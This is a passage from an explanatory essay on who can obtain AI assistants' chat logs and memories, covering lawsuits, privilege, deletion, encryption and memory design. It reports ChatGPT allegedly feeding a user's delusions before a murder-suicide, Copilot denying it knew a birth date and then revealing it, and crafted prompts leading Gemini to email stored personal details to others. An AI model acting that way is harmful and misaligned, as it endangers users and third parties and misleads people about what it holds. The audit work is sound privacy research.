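That December, First County Bank sued OpenAI and Microsoft as Adams's executor, as Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* reports. The bank claims that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions and directed them at his mother. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI declined to give Adams's estate the full chat history, so the bank had to base its complaint largely on what Soelberg had posted.

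Her side contrasts this refusal with OpenAI's conduct in the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. In November 2025 OpenAI argued in its defence that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The comparison isn't exact, because Raine's parents had found his chats on his phone and based their own case on them. But the complaint about fairness is sound, because a company that alone holds the record can quote it when that helps its case and otherwise withhold it as private.

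OpenAI has a reasonable legal basis for caution, because Adams never held the account. Under *Ajemian*, only a dead user's own representative can consent for that user, and the bank represents Soelberg's victim, Adams. OpenAI's terms say that users own what they type and what ChatGPT writes back, so if the chats passed to anyone, they passed to Soelberg's estate.

That estate's administrator, Emily Lyons, has also sued. She filed a federal case about three weeks after the bank's, claiming that ChatGPT drove Soelberg to kill his mother and himself, so she has good reason to consent to disclosure. Her authority over the contents is still open to argument, because a representative in Connecticut can read a user's private messages only if the user explicitly authorised it, according to Triage Cancer's *Estate Planning State Laws*. Soelberg arguably authorised the release of the chats he published,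 but not of the others. A court can avoid that question by ordering OpenAI, as a party to the lawsuit, to produce the chats, and Lyons's consent would answer any objection under the federal Act.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause her case because it overlapped with the bank's, but he refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, because a design that failed to protect Adams from her son might differ from one that failed to protect him from himself. Different parts of the chats may therefore matter in each case.

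The bank's case has moved more slowly. In January a San Francisco judge grouped it with other claims against OpenAI, 13 in all, despite an objection from one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also covers the Raine case. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge halted the cases until a trial judge took over. Neither his order nor Seeborg's ruling decided who may read Soelberg's full logs, but grouping the cases lets one judge settle such questions for all of them.

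The delay looks worse when compared with the stalking lawsuit against OpenAI in April. In that case, the law firm that represents Adams's executor quickly won an order for a living man's chat logs. The speed makes sense because the woman in that case said she was in immediate danger, while Adams can no longer be helped, but that difference doesn't explain why a living man's chats should be easier to get than a dead man's.

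OpenAI should have to produce the complete history to both estates under a protective order. Soelberg published part of it himself, and his representative is relying on it in court. What he wrote about unrelated matters could stay out of the public file. But the bank's lawyers need to see more than the worst passages, because OpenAI will surely want to show a jury any passages where ChatGPT urged him to get help.

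### Which privileges survive

A lawyer's duty of secrecy continues after the client dies. In July 1993 Vincent Foster, a lawyer in the Clinton White House, sought legal advice from James Hamilton about possible investigations into the firing of the White House travel staff. Hamilton took three pages of notes. Nine days later Foster killed himself. Prosecutors wanted the notes and argued that a dead client had little left to fear.

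In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that people care about how death will leave their reputations and families, so a client who expected disclosure after death might tell a lawyer less. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented. She would have let the privilege give way if, for example, a dead client had confessed to a crime for which an innocent person was on trial, a case in which secrecy seems to benefit no one.

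After a death, privilege covers only what it covered before. Most of Arthur's conversations with his assistant were never protected, so they lose no protection when he dies. Federal rules protect his doctor's notes on his heart for fifty years after his death, but not what he typed to the assistant about it. Any legal advice in his chats that was still privileged when he died would stay privileged.

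The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court noted in *Ajemian* that courts in many states let a personal representative waive a dead person's privilege for communications with lawyers, doctors and therapists. So Neil could release advice that Arthur had wanted to keep from him. If Arthur accused the executor of something in the chats, such as taking money from Arthur's account, a court should appoint somebody else to decide whether to waive the privilege.

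Under an old exception, courts generally let a lawyer testify when heirs fight over what a dead client intended, on the theory that the client would want the right people to inherit. If Arthur changed his will a month before he died and cut out Ruth, she could probably see his lawyer's notes about the change. She would also want the chats, which might show that Arthur was confused, that Neil had been pressing him, or that the assistant had first suggested that Ruth didn't deserve her share. The hearsay rule has an exception for what people said about their own wills.

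### Chats for research

Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Months later they found hundreds of pages of conversations in which she had told ChatGPT much more, including the worst of it, which she had also hidden from her therapist.

Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, now wants companies to open such records to researchers. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley attacked Altman in a *Vanity Fair* essay on 9 October 2026 for refusing to release dead users' chats without their consent. Altman had said that experts "aren't sure what to do" about suicidal users. Reiley answered that researchers had been asking for this data to find out. She called the privacy argument "a little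 rich" from an industry that depends on personal information. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safeguards with clinicians' advice.

Her proposal has a precedent in American health privacy rules, which let a hospital give researchers dead patients' records without anyone's consent if the research is about the dead and needs those records. Researchers who study suicide have long combined such records with family interviews. A chat log could show them how a conversation changed from night to night and what the assistant said when it changed, details that no interview can recover.

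But patients know that a hospital keeps a file on them. Sophie chose to keep these conversations from everyone she knew, and it's unclear whether she would have agreed to let strangers read them. Altman's position is weaker for users who are still alive, because OpenAI could ask them for permission. A setting that lets people donate their chats to research after death, like a donor card, would answer his objection for anyone who turned it on.

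Families could also consent under *Ajemian*'s reading of the federal Act, and some, like Reiley, already have the chats. But a collection built this way would be biased. Parents who found disturbing conversations would be more likely to contribute, and the collection would leave out people who survived after an assistant persuaded them to call a friend. OpenAI has both kinds of chats but usually can't tell which users have died. Researchers would have to match accounts with death records in a secure system that let them export findings but not transcripts.

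### Whose wishes should count

*Swidler* offers the best reason to respect Arthur's wishes after his death, even though some people would say they stopped mattering because nothing in the chats can embarrass him now. By its reasoning, honoring dead users' wishes protects living users. As with therapy, living users need a predictable rule that doesn't depend on how sad or curious their relatives are.

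Neil has a real need for information as executor, but it is mostly narrow. To find the investment account, he needs a list of banks and policy numbers, and the provider or a neutral person could search for those and leave the rest unread. Parents who want to know how a child died need much more, possibly whole months of records. Neil's wish to hear his father's voice again gives him a weaker claim to material Arthur kept private, and reading it could hurt him, because Arthur may have spent many evenings complaining about him.

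Ruth's privacy is also at stake, because she had told her father about her panic attacks and her marriage, and he had discussed both with the assistant. If Neil gets the full record, he learns his sister's secrets without her agreement, and her husband's lawyer could then demand them from Neil. Under the model act, an executor owes duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, but mainly to the estate. A judge who releases the chats should therefore remove what Arthur wrote about living people unless the estate needs it.

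If the user left no instructions, the American default of keeping contents closed suits assistants better than the German one, as long as a court can open them for a specific purpose such as tracing money or explaining a death. Parents should have a stronger claim when a young child dies, unless the chats suggest that a parent harmed the child. The provider should preserve a dated copy of the transcripts and the memory summary as soon as it learns of a death, because a judge can reverse a mistaken refusal of access but can't restore deleted records.

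## Which ways of storing memories keep them out of reach?

A provider can store memories in a form it can't read, so anyone who demands them from the provider gets very little. This doesn't protect Ruth against her landlord, because she can still read her memories and a court can order her to produce them. A design that keeps one person out may also make it easier for another to get in. If Ruth kept all her memories on her laptop, the police would get nothing from an AI company, but her husband Daniel would only need access to the laptop to read them.

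The table covers the case where each design works as its maker describes and Ruth deleted nothing to hide it from a court. *Sealed hardware* is a protected part of a server's processor that the company running the server is not supposed to be able to see inside.

| Design | Litigant asking the user | Police with the device | Demand on the provider | Heir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | Only copies she kept | Copies and traces on the device | Usually nothing after 30 days | Only copies she kept |
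| Temporary chat | Nothing she can reopen | Little, once she closes it | A copy for up to 30 days | Nothing in the account |
| Automatic expiry | Chats that haven't expired | Chats that haven't expired | Chats that haven't expired | Chats that haven't expired |
| PIN-locked chat | All relevant chats | Need her PIN, face or fingerprint | All chats the demand covers | Needs her PIN |
| Storage on the device | All relevant chats | Everything, unless she encrypted the disk | Nothing | Everything, with the passcode |
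| Saved chats under a key only she holds | All relevant chats | Everything, if they can unlock the device | Scrambled chats, though new messages are exposed while the server answers | Needs her device or key |
| The same key, plus sealed hardware | All relevant chats | Everything, if they can unlock the device | Scrambled chats | Needs her device or key |

### What a deleted conversation leaves behind

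Suppose Ruth deletes a ChatGPT conversation in which she described a panic attack. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the transcript disappears from her account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Neither she nor the support staff can restore it. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the identifying details and separated the chat from her account.

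Deleting the chat may not remove the doctor's letter, because ChatGPT can save uploaded files to a separate Library. Ruth has to delete the file there too. OpenAI tells business customers that its backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days.

The software may also have saved a note that Ruth has panic attacks. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove the note, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned the attacks, and any other source that mentions them, such as another chat or a connected Gmail account. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

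The controls on the memory summary are easy to misread. If Ruth selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the attacks less often but keeps the information. Another option deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off, but it doesn't delete the old chats. If she turns memory on again, ChatGPT can write the same line from those chats.

A legal demand can interrupt the deletion. If the police send OpenAI a preservation letter on 10 March, the transcript may still be on its servers, and OpenAI would then have to keep it. A letter in May would probably arrive too late. The landlord is in a weaker position than the police, because OpenAI may object to his request until he has tried to get the chats from Ruth. By then the 30 days will usually have passed and the chats will have been deleted, unless a court has ordered OpenAI to keep the data, as one did for millions of users in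 2025.

### Testing whether deletion works

Jarin and colleagues, whose audit compared memory pages with what five products had actually stored, also tested deletion. They deleted all the chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours, and then asked each product whether it remembered each of the invented users' 83 attributes. They ran this test on two sets of accounts. In one set, the users had mentioned the attributes in ordinary conversation. In the other, the users had pasted in emails and notes containing phrases such as "remember this", and then asked for help with the text.

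| Product | Questions that still drew out the right detail, after ordinary conversations | After pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The audit ran about 3,800 conversations in total. An AI model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human reviewers on 99% of a sample of 500. The products still disclosed details such as drug use, a bowel disease and estrangement from parents.

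These numbers don't show that deletion fails, because 48 hours is well within the 30 days OpenAI allows itself, and the researchers didn't report checking again a month later. Copilot had stored far more from the pasted text than from the conversations, but oddly disclosed far less of it after deletion, so timing or some accident with the accounts may explain part of the pattern. Still, if Ruth clears her account on Friday and Daniel opens the laptop on Sunday, he may be able to get the assistant to reveal what she deleted.

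She can't easily check by asking, either. In an earlier stage of the audit, when the researchers asked Copilot directly for a user's birth date, it replied that it didn't know. It then gave the date in response to an indirect request.

The pasted text also raised the share of attributes that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%, and the share that Claude stored from 31% to 47%. A letter in which Ruth's lawyer asks her to remember a hearing date could likewise make an assistant more likely to store everything else in the letter. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks, but in the audit ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes from conversations in which nobody had asked it to remember anything.

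### Temporary and locked chats

A temporary chat expires without any action from Ruth. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, it stays out of her history, creates no memories and isn't used for training. OpenAI can keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons. If she chooses the personalised version, the chat can draw on her existing memories. If she uses a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to an outside service, that service may keep the data longer. If she uses her employer's Enterprise account, her employer can read her temporary chats through its compliance tools for 30 days.

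Regular chats on a personal ChatGPT account have no expiry date, so five years of them accumulate unless Ruth deletes them. An employer, by contrast, can set a retention period for its workspace. Some businesses that build on OpenAI's software also have agreements under which OpenAI never logs their prompts or the replies, so it would have no conversations to hand over if it received a demand for them. But a business that runs its own app on the software may still keep a copy.

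Locked chats are newer and offer much less protection than their name suggests. Tronco (2026) reports in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that OpenAI began introducing them on 20 October 2026. A locked chat disappears from the user's normal history and search, and opening it requires a four-digit PIN or, on some phones, a face or fingerprint. But OpenAI stores the chat as before. According to *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI, locking a chat adds no end-to-end encryption and doesn't move the chat to an encrypted store of its own. The company keeps it for the same length of time as before, and its legal obligations still apply. The lock makes no difference if the police serve OpenAI with a warrant for Ruth's account, and her employer's conversation logs would also include her locked chats.

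The lock helps keep out Daniel, who may know the laptop's password but not the PIN. It also limits what the assistant repeats, because new messages in a locked chat don't add to the memory that regular chats use. If Ruth discusses her $2,500 settlement limit there, the assistant is less likely to put it in an email to her landlord. Anything the system remembered before she locked the chat stays in its general memory.

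Resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes every locked chat. An executor who resets a dead parent's PIN in the hope of reading the chats would lose them instead. If Ruth forgets her PIN during the lawsuit, resetting it could get her into trouble, because it would destroy evidence she has a duty to keep. She should tell her lawyer before trying to reset it.

### Keeping everything on one's own computer

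An assistant's laptop app may store a person's data on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* explains, for example, that files uploaded through ChatGPT's Mac app go to the company's servers. To keep the provider out entirely, a person has to run the model on their own machine.

Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp are three popular programs for running AI models on one's own computer. To find out what they leave behind, Murtuza installed them on clean Windows and Linux machines, entered the same ten prompts in each, shut the machines down normally and searched copies of their disks.

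LM Studio, which looks much like an ordinary chatbot, left the most data behind. All ten prompts and their replies were in readable files in the user's own folder, with the time of each conversation and the name of the model. The program also keeps copies of uploaded documents, which may remain after the user deletes the chat.

Ollama kept a history file of every prompt typed at its command line, but not the replies or the prompts sent from other apps that use Ollama. The most basic program, llama.cpp, keeps no chat history. Murtuza recovered prompts that were part of the command used to start it, because the operating system keeps a list of typed commands. Prompts entered later, in the program's interactive mode, were not on the disk. Investigators might still have found them by copying the computer's working memory before anyone shut it down.

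If Tom, the shopkeeper suspected of hiding money, ran LM Studio to keep his questions from an AI company, he would have left a file of them for anyone who seized his laptop. The study assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the whole disk. If Tom had encrypted his, investigators would need his passcode, and courts disagree about when investigators can make a suspect unlock a device. A cloud backup of the laptop would also give another company a copy of these files.

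### Why an assistant is harder to encrypt than a messenger

When Ruth messages her brother on Signal, her phone scrambles the text and only his phone can unscramble it, so Signal's servers pass on text they can't read. This *end-to-end encryption* works because Signal only carries the message, whereas an AI assistant's provider also has to answer the messages it receives. As Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out, the provider is often one of the ends, so scrambling a message on its way to OpenAI doesn't hide it from OpenAI.

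Memory adds to the difficulty, because the system has to find the relevant memories and give them to the model in readable form before the model can answer a question about Joe's school. If the system also revises its summary in the background, as ChatGPT now does, it has to read old chats while Ruth is asleep. If only her phone held the key to those chats, the revision would have to wait until the phone supplied it.

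A model that runs on the phone itself doesn't have to send text to a server. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) find this arrangement less concerning. But some features need more computing power than a phone has, so their text still has to go to a server.

A service can partly protect conversations by encrypting them after the server has replied. Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, does this with its assistant Lumo. In *Lumo*, Proton promises that it keeps no logs and that only the user's device can decode saved chats. If the police asked Proton for Ruth's old conversations, it would have only scrambled text to give them. But its servers still have to read each new message, so Ruth would have to trust Proton not to copy her words while processing them. A commenter in the forum thread *Signal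 creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* raises the same problem and adds that Lumo did not use sealed hardware to prevent it. A forum comment is weak evidence about Proton's systems, but the problem applies to any service that answers on ordinary servers.

OpenAI lets businesses control the encryption keys to their ChatGPT workspaces and withdraw those keys. A withdrawal takes effect within about an hour. Until then, OpenAI can use the keys to run the service, so a legal demand could still reach readable chats. Because the employer controls the keys, this doesn't help an employee who wants to keep something from the employer.

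### How sealed hardware works

Sealed hardware, which engineers call a *trusted execution environment*, is meant to protect the text while the model reads it. The server's processor runs the AI program in an isolated area and encrypts that area's memory, so the server's other software and the staff should not be able to read it. The processor then produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running. The user's phone compares this with the fingerprint of the company's published program and sends the message only if the two match. The message stays encrypted until it is inside the isolated area.

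Confer, a chatbot from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, combines sealed hardware with a key that only the user holds. The user's own device creates and stores the key, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?*. heise online's *Confer* explains that the hardware must be sealed because whoever operates the server that runs the model would otherwise have access. Marlinspike says that he can't read users' chats, and that ChatGPT and Claude "are not operating private services", though the big companies could build one (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

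Some companies are trying to keep users' data out of their own reach. Apple runs some requests on servers designed to keep the data from the rest of the company. Meta introduced a similar system in WhatsApp, and *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) describes its plan to offer a mode of its assistant Muse in which even Meta couldn't read the conversations. The mode was not yet available in September. By default, Meta could use people's conversations with Muse for training, and some of Muse's privacy options did not apply to people who used Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram.

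In November 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the company's long-term plans included encryption that would make chats inaccessible "to anyone else, even OpenAI". But he also said that automated systems would look for serious dangers and might send some conversations to human reviewers. These promises are hard to reconcile. If software can pass a threatening chat to a reviewer, then OpenAI can read some chats, and a government could press it to widen the list of dangers. A company that stopped passing chats to reviewers would be unable to send the kind of report that led to the arrest in Florida.

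Users of sealed hardware still have to trust several other parties. The chip's maker must have designed it well and kept its signing keys secret. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from such chips using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company that runs the service, or the firm it rents servers from, already has. Somebody independent also has to read the published program, because a matching fingerprint proves only which program is running, not that it is harmless. The app on Ruth's phone has access to everything, so a bad update could expose her memories despite the sealed hardware.

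Even perfect encryption wouldn't stop an assistant from revealing memories when it acts for its user. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to make it include stored details in messages to someone else. They counted a detail only if it reached the recipient and had not come up in that conversation. About 32% of the attempts succeeded, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address and treatment after a miscarriage. If Ruth's assistant emailed such a detail to her landlord, he would have it without needing a subpoena.

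### What a court can order a provider to keep or build

A provider that keeps no records has none to hand over, but a court can sometimes order it to start keeping them. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site did not log its visitors' requests, which passed through its server's working memory and disappeared. A federal magistrate judge in California held that this data was already electronically stored information, and ordered the site to preserve it and produce it with the visitors' internet addresses masked. The judge stressed that the decision depended on the facts of the case, but an AI provider that discards chats immediately after processing them still couldn't be sure of escaping a similar order. Sealed hardware would give the provider a stronger argument against one, because the readable text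 never reaches a part of the server that the provider can copy from.

Proton received such an order in 2021, when the Swiss authorities required it to record the IP address of a French climate activist who used Proton Mail. Proton did not normally keep that information. The order did not expose the contents of the activist's encrypted mailbox, but a similar order for Lumo might expose the contents of messages if it required Proton to copy them while they were decrypted on its servers.

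A court may also demand encryption keys. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over the keys that protected all its users' connections, so that investigators could monitor one user. Its owner, Ladar Levison, shut the service down. In 2014 an appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against him, but didn't decide whether the order had been lawful, because he had not properly raised his objections in the lower court. A provider that never holds its users' keys can't face quite the same choice between handing them over and shutting down.

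It is much less clear whether an American court can make a company build a way in. The government has relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that the act let a judge order a phone company to give modest help with a lawful investigation. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's phone in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the government dropped its demand after the FBI found another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on it. Also in February 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple unlock a different phone.

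An order against a service like Confer would probably have to demand more than the one against Apple. If the company secretly changed the program on its servers to copy one user's chats, the program's fingerprint would change too, and that user's phone should refuse to connect. The company would also have to publish the altered program, where outsiders might notice the change, or send the user an altered app. Writing spyware to use on its own customer would be much more than the modest help that the Supreme Court approved in 1977.

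British law gives the government more power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can secretly issue a notice requiring a company to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied, if a judicial commissioner approves. Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain in February 2025, after press reports that it had received such a notice. An AI company could respond in the same way, and would then be able to read everything those users tell its assistant.

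## What should an assistant be willing to remember?

Nobody can obtain a memory that an assistant never saved. If Ruth's assistant hadn't saved anything about her panic attacks, her landlord, Daniel and the police couldn't read about them there. But the assistant also couldn't take them into account when she asked about a new medication. Whether it's better not to save such a memory depends on how likely other people are to get it and how much they could hurt her with it. It also depends on whether people say less when they know that somebody might read what they write.

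### Do people hold back?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about US government surveillance of the internet. In a 2016 study, Penney examined whether the news changed what people read. The study tracked monthly views of 48 articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords on a Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and had 81 million views in that time.

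Average monthly views were 19.5% lower after the leaks. To account for existing trends, Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them. This showed an immediate drop of more than 30%. Without the article on Hamas, which drew enormous traffic during two conflicts in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%, and monthly views went from growing to shrinking.

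Penney had no true control group, because the news could have reached anyone. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift would explain a slow decline better than a sudden one. The review also mentions an earlier study that found Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5%. People probably did avoid some subjects, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

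Research on chatbots relies mostly on what users say about themselves. Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* (2026), and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), based on 18 interviews, found that users often didn't fully understand the memory feature. Users who don't know that an assistant is keeping a record can't hold back because of it.

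In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, nine participants feared that the government could see their conversations, including those about abortion. Reminders about privacy can also make people more careful. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that a privacy panel added to a chatbot had made them more cautious about what they typed.

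But people often confide in chatbots despite their worries. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found "a stark disconnect between user concerns and behavior". According to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits from alarming results, but this one fits the other evidence.

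Memory may also encourage people to say more. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people over several sessions and found that those who felt the AI remembered them tended to disclose more in the next session. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) tested an assistant on AI-simulated users and found that they disclosed more when it brought up facts it remembered, and less when those mentions were removed. Simulated users are weak evidence about people, but if the effect is real, Ruth's record grows partly because being remembered leads her to tell the assistant more.

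None of this research tested whether people confide less once they learn that a court can order disclosure. OpenAI could investigate this with data it already has. On 5 June 2025 it told users that it was preserving their deleted chats for a lawsuit. Much as Penney did, it could compare how often people discussed their health before and after that date, and publish only the totals. For now, the evidence is a poor basis for predicting that fear of subpoenas will silence people, though it better supports designs that don't depend on users being careful.

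### A rule for keeping or forgetting

A simple rule can help a designer or a user decide. Keep an item only while

V > p × H

where V is what it is worth each month for the assistant to remember it, p is the chance in any month that someone compels access to it, and H is the harm if they do. V should include only the benefit over typing the fact again when it is needed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a remembered item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disclosed each month and that disclosure would do $50,000 of harm. The expected cost is $5 a month, so the item is worth remembering only if its value is more than $5 a month. Over ten years, or 120 months, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰, about 1.2%.

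Government demands to providers would account for almost none of a risk that large. OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts in the second half of 2025. Given the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that Jarin and colleagues cite, that is about 1 user in 64 million each month. Family disputes could account for much more. Roughly 1 American adult in 200 divorces each year. Nobody knows what share of them have to hand over their chats, but if it were a quarter, divorce alone would produce a monthly chance of about 1 in 10,000.

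We can apply the rule to three people. Ruth is allergic to shellfish. Daniel told his own assistant about an affair that ended last year. Elena, who teaches at Ruth's school, once overstayed a student visa and is using an assistant to prepare her green card application. The dollar figures are again invented.

| Item | Monthly value | Harm if exposed | Expected monthly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
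| Ruth's allergy | $2 | $50 | Half a cent | Keep |
| Daniel's affair | 10 cents | $50,000 | $5 | Forget |
| Elena's visa history, during her application | $60 | $500,000 | $50 | Keep |
| Elena's visa history, after approval | $1 | $500,000 | $50 | Forget |

Deciding whether an assistant should remember an allergy is easy, and most of what assistants save is probably closer in sensitivity to an allergy than to an affair. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports that about 65% of 12,112 ChatGPT memories from 766 users recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. An AI model labelled the memories, so the percentage is approximate.

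The rule helps Daniel only if he applies it while the risk still looks negligible. If Ruth files for divorce, the monthly chance that she gets his chats might rise to 1 in 20, and the expected cost to $2,500, but by then he has a duty to preserve the chats.

Elena's result depends heavily on a guess about her monthly chance. If it is 1 in 5,000 instead, the cost doubles to $100, and the assistant should forget her history even during the application. She also has less legal protection than Tom, the shopkeeper, would have in a criminal trial. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that evidence officers obtained unlawfully can generally be used in deportation hearings. She would be safer keeping her visa dates on paper and typing them into a temporary chat when she needs help with a form.

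### What the rule leaves out

A legal demand usually exposes many items at once, and facts can do more harm together than separately. When they do, adding up the expected cost of each item understates the total. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who works as a senior data engineer at a named company and whose wife, Maria, is pregnant. Each fact might pass the rule alone, but together they could identify him. Suppose an assistant holds 1,000 facts that would each cause $30 of harm if exposed. The rule puts the total expected cost at $3 a month. If exposing the whole profile would cause $200,000 of harm, the actual expected cost is $20 a month.

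The rule also counts only harm to the user. Garimella found that 703 of the memories identified somebody else and more than one user in four had at least one such memory. These memories included children's names and ages and what former partners had done. Daniel gains nothing when Ruth's assistant remembers his drinking, but he bears much of the harm if a court reads about it. Sharing an account can also expose another person's information without any lawsuit. One woman in the reproductive health study shared her account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information to her.

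The person whom a saved memory could harm usually doesn't decide to save it. In Garimella's sample, users had visibly asked for only 0.6% of the memories, and the system wrote the rest on its own. A provider benefits from a detailed memory because it makes the product more useful and harder to leave, but the user is the one who could lose custody of a child if a judge reads it. Left to itself, a provider will therefore tend to save too much.

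The largest omission is that a record can help its owner. Suppose the police investigating the thallium poisoning obtain a list of everyone who asked about the poison, and Ruth is on it. The rest of her conversation shows she was preparing a lesson on an Agatha Christie novel. If she had deleted the conversation but the assistant's summary still noted an interest in thallium, she would be worse off than if she had kept everything or nothing. An assistant that deletes a conversation should therefore also delete what it concluded from it.

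### Asking, expiring and warning

An assistant could ask before it saves anything sensitive. The users in Garimella's study had about 16 memories each, and about a third of these went beyond preferences and work, so an assistant would have needed to ask each person only five or six questions in total. Newer systems that continually rewrite a summary might have to ask more often.

The question can give away the secret, though. If the speaker in Ruth's kitchen asks whether it should remember her meeting with a divorce lawyer, Daniel may hear it. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) addresses this in Reconsider, a set of instructions for AI companions. When permission is unclear, the companion asks one question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal what the memory contains. At other times it may mention the memory, use it to shape the reply without mentioning it, or ignore it.

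Guo and colleagues based the instructions on interviews with companion users, who complained that companions brought up accurate memories at the wrong time. One user was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. The researchers then had five AI models answer 80 invented scenarios with and without the instructions. Two AI judges preferred the replies with the instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but the study did not test the instructions on people. Reconsider also changes only what a companion says, not what it stores. A companion could avoid mentioning Daniel's affair for years and still have a record of it when Ruth's lawyer asked for one.

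Expiry limits how long a memory stays in the file. One user told Guo and colleagues that an AI companion should remember a passing mood for a week at most. For *What should AI forget?* (2026), Xu, Ding and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the incidents into 15 categories, including health, money and legal proceedings, and less obvious ones such as negative self-image and conflicts with acquaintances. They then built a system called FENCE that applies expiry limits by category.

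FENCE protects all 15 categories unless the user changes the settings. When it detects a protected subject, it keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours. The user can extend this to three days or a week, or choose to keep the conversation. Unlike a temporary chat, FENCE works even if the user realises only later that she has said too much. Some people in the survey had confided while drunk, distressed or short of sleep, when few would have thought to change a setting first.

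Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory controls in sessions of about an hour and found it more usable and trustworthy. The test doesn't show how well it would work over several years. Deleting whole conversations may also be too crude, because Ruth could lose a good lesson plan by mentioning a headache in the same conversation. The prototype also sent its messages to Google's Gemini to get replies, and Xu and colleagues didn't study risks on the provider's side. A real version would have to delete the provider's copy too, or a subpoena could still reach it.

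Another option is to save what users say but not what the software infers about them. This would change a lot. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found psychological insights in 52% of the 2,050 ChatGPT memories it examined. The assistant could still work out from old transcripts that Ruth sleeps badly before school inspections, but only when she asked, and it would then discard the conclusion. Someone with access to her account could ask the same question, but nobody could search a ready-made database of everyone's weaknesses, and Tom would not have to explain the assistant's guess about his motives to a jury.

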